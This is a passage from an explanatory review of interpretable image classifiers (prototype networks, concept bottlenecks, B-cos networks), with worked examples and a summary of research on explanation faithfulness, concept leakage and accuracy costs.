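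The final sum is as readable as a linear model, and the network uses each similarity score to make its prediction, but the backbone that produces the features stays opaque. A wing may score 4.392 because of its stripes, its colour or its outline, and the explanation doesn't show which. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, lists three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the backbone has learned.

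### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype comes with a picture but no name. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the names in advance. One part of the model, g, estimates the named concepts from the picture x, and another part, f, predicts the label from those estimates alone:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one for the same 200 bird species. Its g was an Inception v3 network that predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and its f was a single layer of weights that predicted the species from them.

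The following example has three concepts and two species. Each estimate runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the two right-hand columns show f's weights:

| Concept | Estimate | Weight for species A | Weight for species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 0.1 | 4 | −1 |
| Long beak | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Striped belly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The logit for A is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1 and the logit for B is −0.1 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.4, so the model answers B. A birdwatcher looks at the list and sees that the wings are red but in shadow. She changes the score for red wings from 0.1 to 1 and f runs again. The logit for A rises to 5.7 and the logit for B falls to 1.5, so the model now answers A. She could make this correction from the colour of the wings alone, without knowing either species.

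The edit changes only the model's estimate about the bird, so the result explains how the model makes its prediction, not cause and effect in the real world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which could help a model predict arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

To build such a model, developers take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train it on pictures with labels for both the concepts and the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

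- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates, including their errors.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error.

How f is trained affects how well corrections work. An independently trained f learns from true concept values, so a corrected value resembles the inputs it was trained on. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, f takes the concepts' logits, which have no natural "true" value. The researchers set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of the values seen in training to mark it as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent. Corrections helped these models less than the independent one.

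The researchers tested correction by replacing the models' concept estimates with the concept labels. For a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model also improved substantially, but only after the researchers corrected several groups of concepts, where one group might be all the concepts for wing colour. The bird results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

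Corrections can also fail. In a joint knee model with λ set too low, the concept units no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and replacing their values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped knee models less when f was a single layer of weights, which is easier to read, than when it was a small three-layer network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

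A post-hoc probe can also detect concepts in a network that wasn't trained to predict them. On the bird data, linear probes of an ordinary network got about 9% of the concept labels wrong on average, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe doesn't let a user correct the network.

Later versions relax this design. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one that predicts the concepts in sequence, each depending on the ones before, and another that models how concepts vary together. If a model has learned that red and black wings rarely occur together, correcting one can update the other. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which lets extra information reach the final prediction. Side channels carry extra information separately from the concepts, but this can make corrections less effective.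 If the side channel also carries information about wing colour, that information still affects the prediction after someone overwrites the wing colour estimate.

In the bird model, a user can read the concept estimates and all the weights from concepts to species. In the knee model, f is a small neural network, so users can read and edit the concepts but have to experiment to learn how f combines them. In both models, g is an ordinary deep network. The name "red wings" describes what its output was trained to match, not how the network computes it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) argues that the outputs may not correspond to anything meaningful in the picture, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the layer is not a real bottleneck.

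### B-cos networks

Prototypes and concepts make the final part of a network interpretable. B-cos networks change every layer so that a single list of weights can summarise how the network computes the logit from the pixels.

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace this with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

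where ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, ŵᵀx is the ordinary weighted sum, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The designer chooses B. With B = 1 the unit is an ordinary linear one, and larger values shrink the output more when the directions differ.

Suppose the input is x = (3, 4), which has length 5, the weights are ŵ = (1, 0), and B = 2. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the weights were (0.6, 0.8), which is the input's direction, the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 5, the largest possible for weights of length 1.

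The network reaches its highest possible logit for the right class only if the weights in every layer point in the same direction as their inputs. Training that raises this logit therefore turns the weights towards patterns typical of the class. Böhle and colleagues use a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, because it directly rewards large logits.

The factor of 0.6 can also be counted as part of the weights. For this input, the unit acts like a linear unit with weights 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and (0.6, 0) applied to (3, 4) gives 1.8. Every layer becomes a table of such weights, and tables applied one after another combine into one, just as multiplying by 0.6 and then by 0.5 is the same as multiplying by 0.3. For a network with L layers,

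f(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x = W(x) x.

Each colour value's contribution is its weight in W(x) times the value itself, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

An ordinary ReLU network has no such summary. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, write its output as W(x)x + b(x), where W(x) is the gradient and b(x) is the combined effect of all the biases. A map of the inputs' contributions leaves out b(x), just as the input-times-gradient example left out the bias of −6. In a deep network, b(x) differs from picture to picture.

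B-cos networks therefore have no biases in their layers. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and removed the constants that these layers add or subtract. The one remaining exception is in vision transformers, which add numbers that encode each patch's position. Part of the logit comes from these numbers, so the contributions of the patches alone don't quite add up to the logit.

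Black pixels would leave another gap in the explanation, because a value of 0 can't contribute anything. B-cos networks avoid this by giving each pixel six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so the pixels of a black bird can receive credit, which they can't under integrated gradients with a black baseline.

The user sees a colour picture made from the weights, and it often shows parts of the object in recognisable detail. The software includes only pixels with a positive total contribution, so the picture leaves out evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM does. The underlying map of contributions gives the complete account.

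Users can apply the same method to a unit inside the network. Böhle and colleagues did this with a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, and found units that respond to wheels, faces or eyes. They also found several that respond to watermarks, which a developer would want to know about.

Even a complete account doesn't show what would happen if an input changed. In the example above, the contributions are 1.8 and 0. But replacing the 4 with 0 gives the input (3, 0), whose cosine is 1, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second input therefore lowers the output by 1.2, although its contribution is 0. This happens because W(x) treats the factor of 0.6 as a constant, much as HiLRP's rule for normalisation does with its divisor. The plain gradient at this point is (0.984, −0.288). Multiplying it by the inputs gives 2.952 and −1.152, which also add up to 1.8, so this account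 is complete too, but it gives the second input a negative contribution instead of 0.

Writing a model's output as W(x)x does not by itself make the model interpretable. Any function f(x₁, x₂) equals (f/x₁) · x₁ + 0 · x₂ whenever x₁ isn't zero, so even an opaque network has a "complete" explanation that credits its whole output to the first input. B-cos also pushes the weights to resemble the input and calculates them by a fixed rule.

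*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) introduces PiNets, which compute a coefficient for every pixel, multiply each coefficient by its pixel and add up the results, so the explanation directly produces the output. One version classified simple shapes very accurately, but its coefficients located the shapes hardly better than chance. Lobet and Chiaromonte think that the early layers had already determined the class and that the coefficients simply carried this answer to the output. Replacing the final part of the network with one that builds up the coefficients as a spatially coherent picture largely solved the problem.

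In a B-cos network, a reader can see how much each part of a picture contributed to one logit, but not how the network arrived at the weights W(x) behind those contributions. These weights also change from picture to picture. In a B-cos transformer, W(x) includes the attention weights as fixed numbers, so the map shows what passed through them but not why they have those values.

### Training with masked inputs

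Removing a word or covering an image patch is the most direct way to find out whether a model used it. As with deletion scores, the problem is that an ordinary model has not been trained on inputs with missing parts. Developers can fix this without changing the architecture by replacing random words with a mask token, or covering random patches, and training the model to give the correct label for these inputs.

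Madsen and colleagues discuss this approach in their 2024 paper under the name "faithfulness measurable models". They cite earlier work that applied it to the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. After training, the effect of a set S of words is

Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x with the words in S masked).

A model might give "The film was not good" a 10% probability of being a positive review. If masking "not" raises the probability to 85%, then "not" lowered it by 75 points. If masking "good" raises it to 25%, then "good" lowered it by 15 points, because the blank after "not" could also hide "bad", which would make the review more positive. A model trained with masked words learns to estimate the label from the visible words, allowing for everything the hidden word might have been. The score therefore compares the actual word with plausible alternatives rather than with its absence.

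The user can receive either such a score for each word or the set of words that matters most. Finding that set requires a search, because a 20-word review has 15,504 possible sets of five words. The search can start from any explanation, even a random one, and keep changes that increase the measured effect. Madsen and colleagues consider efficient search one of the approach's open problems.

FastSHAP's surrogate also learns from incomplete inputs, but here the model that makes the predictions is itself trained this way. The test also measures what this model uses, whereas ROAR measures what a newly trained model could use.

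Training with parts of the input removed prepares a model only for similar removals. If developers masked at most 15% of the words in each training text, a text with half its words masked still differs from the training data. A model trained on film reviews with random gaps may also produce odd outputs for legal documents with gaps.

This explanation fails the computation-path test for built-in explanations because the model never uses Δ(S) to reach its output. Madsen and colleagues place it in its own category, between the post-hoc and intrinsic approaches. It shows how much removing part of the input changes the prediction, but every layer inside the model stays as opaque as before. For example, someone can learn that masking "not" changes the prediction by 75 points, but not how the model combined "not" with "good".

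## Do built-in explanations hold up when tested?

A quantity can be part of a model's computation and still mislead people about what it means, as attention weights did, so Jacovi and Goldberg want models with built-in explanations to be tested like post-hoc methods. In their 2021 survey, Madsen and colleagues say that "white-box", a common name for these models, is slightly misleading because often only part of the model is transparent.

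Jacovi and Goldberg also consider pass-or-fail verdicts on faithfulness unproductive. An explanation leaves out information about the model, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

### Similarity to the network and to the eye

ProtoPNet computes the logit as an exact sum over similarity scores, so the doubtful part is the similarity. The network measures it between backbone features, and the result can differ from the similarity a person sees between two pictures. For example, the earlier wing prototype has features (1, 0). A patch of bark with features (0.98, 0.05) would score 5.8, while another wing that looks the same to a person but has features (0.6, 0.8) would score only 0.8. An explanation that matched the bark to the wing would accurately describe the model's computation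 but make no sense to a birdwatcher.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, credit Hoffmann and colleagues with being the first, in 2021, to question ProtoPNet's interpretability on these grounds. Hoffmann and colleagues broke its explanations with slightly altered pictures and with tampered training data. *This looks like what?* reproduces a case in which, even without an attacker, ProtoTree gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to matches that people may find quite dissimilar.

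Baniecki and Biecek took the idea further with ProtoViT, a prototype model built on a vision transformer. They trained it to recognise 200 bird species, then searched a collection of car photographs for the patches whose features came closest to each bird prototype. They replaced the bird prototypes with these car patches and fine-tuned the model briefly. For comparison, they also trained models that used car photographs in the projection step from the start. The table shows the accuracy on birds:

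| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes swapped in later | Car prototypes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% |

In the altered models, a bird's eye matched a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4, and black wings matched black car doors. A blue piece of a car contributed most to recognising a lazuli bunting, a blue bird.

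The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes make sense, and it suggests that even a convincing match between two black wings may rest on colour alone. It doesn't prove that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because the researchers needed full access to the model to make the swap, and anyone who saw the whole cars would notice it.

Baniecki and Biecek also tested whether prototypes would reveal tampering. They used PIP-Net, which shows its prototype matches as heat maps, to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. They fine-tuned it so that a small pattern in a corner of the picture reversed the diagnosis, while the explanation stayed close to the clean picture's. With one backbone, the pattern changed 91.0% of the skin lesion diagnoses, and accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. PIP-Net is also designed to abstain when no prototype matches,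 but the medical models treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained as intended.

### The heat map around a match

Prototype models usually mark the matching part of a new picture with a box or heat map, but they don't use this marking to reach their output. ProtoPNet's boxes come from an enlarged grid, like Grad-CAM's heat maps, and are just as approximate. The marking is therefore a post-hoc explanation added to a built-in one, and it can mark the wrong place even when the similarity score is right.

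*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, by Sacha and colleagues and by Carmichael and colleagues, which found that prototype models tend to misplace the regions that matter for classification. The rectangles drawn around these regions can add another error. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a prototype whose heat lay on irrelevant background, while the rectangle around it also included parts of the object. The researchers replaced the rectangle with an outline of the most active area, which fixes the drawing but not the misplaced heat.

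Turbé and colleagues tested several prototype models on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds assembled from beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Researchers know which parts distinguish the species, so they can check whether an explanation identifies the right ones. PIP-Net scored zero on this check, even though its prototypes looked good to people and each one very consistently matched the same body part. ProtoViT did well on most measures, but its prototypes often switched between body parts. These scores depend partly on how the researchers converted prototype matches into an importance for each part, so a low score may reflect that conversion as well as the model.

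Turbé and colleagues also found that the prototypes shown to users often account for less than half of the prediction. For example, if all the prototypes together add 12 to a logit and the three on display add 5, the explanation covers 42% of the total. On FunnyBirds, an average of 504 ProtoViT prototypes had non-zero importance. The researchers propose printing the covered share next to every explanation, which would warn users about the missing part but would not make so many prototypes easier to read.

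ProtoFM is an attempt to train better prototypes. It keeps a large image network, DINOv2, frozen and learns prototypes on top of it. Training shows the model two altered versions of each picture and rewards it for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both. A second training term keeps patches together if DINOv2 gives them similar features. ProtoFM's consistency score was 0.65, lower than PIP-Net's, and it fell to 0.37 without the second term. But ProtoFM averaged 0.92 on the FunnyBirds benchmark's tests of explanation quality, higher than all 24 combinations of model and explanation method in the original FunnyBirds study, some of which were post-hoc. Prototype models therefore don't have to score poorly, although this result comes from ProtoFM's own developers and from images of artificial birds.

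### Concepts that carry more than their names

The named estimates in a concept bottleneck can mislead in a different way, by carrying information that their names don't suggest. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a model predicts whether the person in a photograph is a man, and one of its concepts is "sports". Men and women in the training pictures play sports equally often, so the true concept contains no information about gender. The model's estimates might be:

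| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Playing sports | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Not playing sports | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is always predicted correctly. But the exact value also reveals the person's gender, and the next layer can learn to use that information. A user who saw a woman playing sports might correct 0.75 to 1, and the model would then classify her as a man. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help predict "male".

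*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors can assess from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, or how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

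### How researchers detect leakage

In one experiment, a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and its only concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Both true concepts are 0 for the other eight digits, half of which are odd. If all digits are equally common, a model that used only the true concepts could be right at most 60% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts how Mahinpei and colleagues used this task to show that soft estimates, such as 0.1 or 0.2 in place of 0, carry extra information about the answer. This leakage appeared even though the concept part had finished training before the label part began.

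Parisini and colleagues measure the extra information directly. For concept *i*, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's estimate, cᵢ is the true concept and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty disappears once the concept is known. In the sports example, the true concept removes none of the uncertainty about gender and the estimate removes all of it, so the score is 1. A companion score measures how much more the estimates reveal about one another than the true concepts do.

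Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, giving the concept labels ten times less weight in one of them. Both models scored 1.000 accuracy on the concepts and on the task. The researchers then replaced the concept estimates with the true values. The model with more concept supervision lost no accuracy. The other fell 67 percentage points below the accuracy its final layer could reach when trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this gap and the concepts-task leakage score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

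A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four concept models. ECBM scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. ECBM leaked little through its concepts because it predicted the label from the image instead.

### Closing the leak or controlling it

The most direct remedy is to round each estimate to 0 or 1, so that 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1, and to train the final layer separately on true concepts. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in such "hard" models. Giving the concept labels more weight during training also helps, but in their experiments it never eliminated leakage from models with unrounded estimates, and too much weight hurt performance on the main task.

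Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that closing every leak makes many models useless, because people rarely label every concept that matters. For example, a model that classifies animals without a concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. He wants to let the missing information through while keeping each named concept where users can correct it. He adds a training term that penalises wrong predictions made after the true concepts replace the model's estimates. The final layer then learns to take the named information from the concepts and only the rest from elsewhere.

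He tested this on the bird pictures with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 extra unnamed activations beside the concepts, and the other had none and did not leak:

| | With 500 unnamed activations | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Correcting concepts also helped the leaky model more. On average, the two models' final layers shared 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species. Two concepts-only models with different random seeds shared 4.45. Without the new training term, the leaky model shared only 2.01.

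These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents users from correcting a model, but the explanation is still incomplete. The leaky model's much higher accuracy must come largely from the unnamed activations, and comparing the five largest weights shows little about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that a model limited to the same incomplete concepts explains no more and is far less accurate. This is a good argument if the user wants to correct wing colours, but a poor one if an auditor wants to rule out the use of gender, because information about gender could pass through the unnamed activations.

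Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model, makes a similar compromise. Each of its logits is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger training runs, more of the prediction went through the concepts, and the concepts matched their labels more closely. The sum shows how much each concept contributed, but whether the names fit the concepts still needs testing. So far, the developers have measured this with their own metrics.

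### People judging both kinds of explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared post-hoc and built-in explanations on the same tasks in studies with nearly 1,000 people. The methods included Grad-CAM and the built-in models ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores. All the methods explained classifications of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

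In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred models with explanations, and wanted 6.2% to 10.9% higher accuracy before switching to a model without them.

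Kim and colleagues simplified the built-in explanations for their study. A full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps per picture, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers asked participants to make only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, they showed the matching patches and left out most technical details. Participants also rated how similar the patches looked, and their ratings differed from the models' scores.

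These results concern usefulness rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well look convincing, for instance if two species share a wing pattern. But the results undermine a common reason for choosing a model with built-in explanations, that people will notice its mistakes by reading its reasoning.

Davoodi and colleagues criticised the study for testing only two prototype models on a single dataset, asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and hiding the similarity values the models use. In their own study, people chose the better of two image patches, which is an easier judgment. They used pictures of birds, cars and animals to test six prototype models and ACE, a post-hoc method that also presents concepts as patches. But participants had to prefer patches that showed identifying parts of the subject. They would choose a clear picture of a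 beak even if the model relied on the branch, so this method measures plausibility as well.

### What an opaque backbone leaves unexplained

Developers can draw better boxes, show how much of a score is missing, and train models so that corrections work, all without changing the backbone. But none of these repairs shows why the backbone rates two patches as similar, or what evidence it used to estimate a concept. For example, rounding "sports" to 0 or 1 removes the gender signal from the exact value, but the backbone might still detect sports from a team logo or a patch of grass.

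Researchers have tried to narrow this gap. *This looks like what?* describes LucidPPN, a prototype model that shows how colour contributes to a match, though not shape or texture. Other researchers ask people to find and remove prototypes that respond to the background, which works only if each prototype has one clear meaning. For concept bottlenecks, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* uses saliency maps to argue that a model may estimate concepts accurately from unrelated parts of the picture. That evidence is only as reliable as the maps, so checking an interpretable model can still depend on flawed post-hoc methods.

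*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opaque backbone with a B-cos network and inserts a sparse autoencoder between its layers. The rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the output depends on the autoencoder's features, which serve as concepts. Every logit is a sum of contributions from these concepts, and every concept's activation is a sum of contributions from pixels. When the model mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball, the researchers could see that features for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both logits.

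FaCT tests its concept contributions by deleting concepts from the most to the least important. The logit fell faster with this ranking than with rankings from post-hoc importance measures. In one layer, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse because those concepts contributed to every decision. In a user study, 38 participants found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the ordinary channels of a B-cos network. Showing which pixels had activated a concept raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five.

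FaCT therefore shows which pixels a concept responded to, something prototypes and concept bottlenecks leave unclear. It has the same limits as B-cos contributions, which do not show what would happen if a pixel changed. Its concepts also have no built-in names. The researchers obtained words such as "balls" and "jerseys" from CLIP-Dissect, a separate labelling tool, and picked the best of its top three suggestions for each concept. Those names are post-hoc explanations and need the same checks as any other.

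## What do built-in interpretable models cost in accuracy, labels and computing?

Many developers assume that a model people can read must be less accurate than one they cannot. On the training data, this is close to a mathematical fact. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapt a formula from Rudin and colleagues in which training an interpretable model means minimising

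(1/n) Σᵢ l(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + C · penalty(f).

Here l is the model's error on training example *i*, the penalty grows as the model *f* becomes harder to read, and C sets how much readability counts. Increasing C can raise the lowest reachable training error but never lower it. A restricted model can still do better on new cases than an unrestricted one, because it has less room to memorise chance patterns in the training data. Whether the restriction helps or hurts accuracy on new cases has to be measured.

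### Tables of data

Rudin claimed in 2018 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her example is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years, as COMPAS does. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. Neither was very accurate, since future arrests are hard to predict from such records, so a more complex model has little room to improve on the rules.

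She also argued that readable models become more accurate over time because people can see what is wrong with them. A developer would find and correct a fault like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, then look for similar faults in other columns.

Rudin's more general argument uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well. She reasoned that if this set is large, it probably contains at least one simple model. If one accurate model in 10,000 is simple, a set of a million would contain about 100 simple models, while a set of ten would almost certainly contain none. But this assumes that a fixed share of accurate models is simple, and for some data that share may be zero. For example, millions of different neural networks can tell a goldfish from a shark, but a four-line rule about pixel values is unlikely to do so. The argument gives a reason to look for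 a simple model, though Rudin accepts that finding one can take considerable computing and expert time.

Comparisons on tabular data mostly support her. InterpretML, Microsoft's library for explainable boosting machines (the additive models described earlier), includes test results from its developers. In predicting which adults have a high income, the additive model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.928, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.927 for XGBoost, a popular opaque method, and 0.907 for logistic regression. On a small heart disease dataset, the additive model scored 0.898 and XGBoost scored 0.851.

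Laub and colleagues built an additive model for insurers. Each rating factor, such as a driver's age, has its own small neural network, and so does each selected pair of factors. Training keeps the number of factors small and the curves smooth, and it can force a curve to only rise or only fall if an insurer requires it. They report that the model predicted claims better than other methods in most of their comparisons, which included traditional actuarial models and opaque ones. The developers of both additive models ran these tests themselves, but the results are consistent with Rudin's claim. The models lose little accuracy because each column is already a meaningful feature.

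### Photographs

Individual pixels mean little on their own, so interpretable image models keep a deep network and add parts to it, which can lower accuracy or require more labels or computing. In Chen and colleagues' original tests on bird pictures, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of an ordinary network with the same backbone. It was less accurate with ResNets and DenseNets and more accurate with two older VGG networks.

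Koh and colleagues' bird model was right on 80.1% of pictures when its two parts trained together, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. When the parts trained independently, accuracy fell to 76.0%, although this version responded best to corrections. Their knee model lost no accuracy, and its typical error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (0.42 against 0.44). A plausible reason is that its ten concepts cover most of what doctors use to grade arthritis. Gao and colleagues explain that strict bottlenecks generally discard any useful information the chosen concepts don't capture. In an extreme case, Espinosa Zarlenga's model with only 22 bird concepts was 47.6% accurate.

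The concepts also need labels. The bird dataset records 312 attributes for each of 11,788 pictures, or nearly 3.7 million answers from crowd workers. Koh and colleagues found the answers so noisy that they kept only 112 attributes and replaced individual answers with each species' majority vote. Birds are relatively cheap to label because people without training can judge the colour of a wing, but radiologists had to grade the knees.

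Concept labels can reduce the number of images needed for training. With about a quarter of the training X-rays, the knee bottleneck model did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. This helps when images are scarcer than experts' time. Prototype and B-cos models need only the class labels that any classifier needs, but the features they learn have no names.

The accuracy loss is less predictable for B-cos networks trained from scratch. According to figures that Arya and colleagues collected, a B-cos ResNet-50 reaches 75.9% on ImageNet, while the ordinary network reaches 76.1% with its older weights and 80.9% with its newer ones. The loss is therefore 0.2 or 5 points, depending on which training recipe the ordinary network used. The smallest vision transformer lost more than ten points.

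### Converting a trained network

Training from scratch also wastes the computing that went into existing networks. Arya and colleagues therefore convert a finished network into a B-cos network, a process they call B-cosification. It takes four steps:

1. **Add the colour channels.** B-cos networks read six numbers per pixel instead of three. After the usual rescaling of the input, each added number is simply the negative of an original one. Developers can therefore halve every weight in the first layer and give the other half, with its sign reversed, to the added channel. If a weight of 4 met a red value of 0.5, the result was 2. The new weights of 2 and −2 meet 0.5 and −0.5, and the result is still 2.
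2. **Leave the ReLUs and the weights' lengths alone.** B-cos networks usually have no ReLUs and scale each list of weights to length 1. Neither is necessary for the explanation, and in many networks a normalisation layer cancels any such scaling anyway.
3. **Set B to 2 and every bias to 0.** Up to this point the network computes exactly what it did before, because an ordinary layer is a B-cos layer with B = 1 and a bias. This step changes its outputs.
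4. **Fine-tune the network on its original task**, so that the weights adapt to the change.

Raising B gradually, or letting training choose it, had no clear benefit over changing it at once. Removing the biases greatly improved the explanations. Arya and colleagues tested this with grids of nine pictures, measuring how much of the heatmap for a class fell on the picture of that class. A converted ResNet-18 scored 47.2 with biases and 87.6 without them, and its accuracy hardly changed. The same kind of map scored 21.4 for the original network.

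The table gives ImageNet accuracy for some of their networks. The last two are vision transformers that begin with a few convolutional layers.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0× |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0× |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0× |
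| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0× |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 9.0× |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 1.4× |
| ViTc-B | 76.8% | 77.1% | 76.7% | none |
| ViTc-L | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | none |

The speedup is the 90 passes through the training data that a B-cos network gets when trained from scratch, divided by the number a converted network needs to become equally accurate. ViT-S needed ten passes, a speedup of 9.0. But its target accuracy was 69.2%, five points below that of the ordinary network it was converted from, and the speedup leaves out the computing used to train that ordinary network. For DenseNet-121, Arya and colleagues also give a speedup of 4.7 beside their training curves. Their average of 5.2 covers only the ten networks that reached the target, which excludes the two larger transformers with convolutional layers.

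Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the originals. Some of that gain may come from extra training that the originals did not get. Converting the newer ResNet-50 weights, the most informative case for someone who already has a strong network, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. They trained it on either ImageNet or about three million captioned pictures, far less data than CLIP's original training used. The converted model was less accurate than the original at recognising classes it had not trained on, but more accurate than a B-cos network that learned to imitate CLIP through a single added layer. Gao and colleagues list a similar conversion for language models.

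However accurate it is, a converted network has different weights from the original and gives different answers on some inputs, so its explanations apply only to the new network. A hospital that wants to replace its classifier can use them, but an investigator can't use them to find out why the old classifier missed a tumour last year.

### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

Converting a trained model takes less computing when the whole backbone stays frozen, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck. This method measures how strongly a picture's features point in the direction of each named concept, then trains a single layer of weights to predict the class from these measurements. The concept directions can come from labelled pictures, as in TCAV, or from the text encoder of a model like CLIP, in which case no concept labels are needed.

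"Post-hoc" here means that developers add the concepts after training the original model. Whether the result explains that model depends on how they use it. If they use the bottleneck to make the predictions, it is a new built-in interpretable model, and its weights accurately describe its last step. If they keep the original model in service and train the bottleneck to imitate its answers, the weights describe only the imitator. For example, if the original recognises dentists by their masks and the imitator's concepts include "white coat" but not "mask", the imitator can copy most of the answers by using the coat. It will then give weight to a feature the original may never have used. The linear model of COMPAS that depended on race has the same problem.

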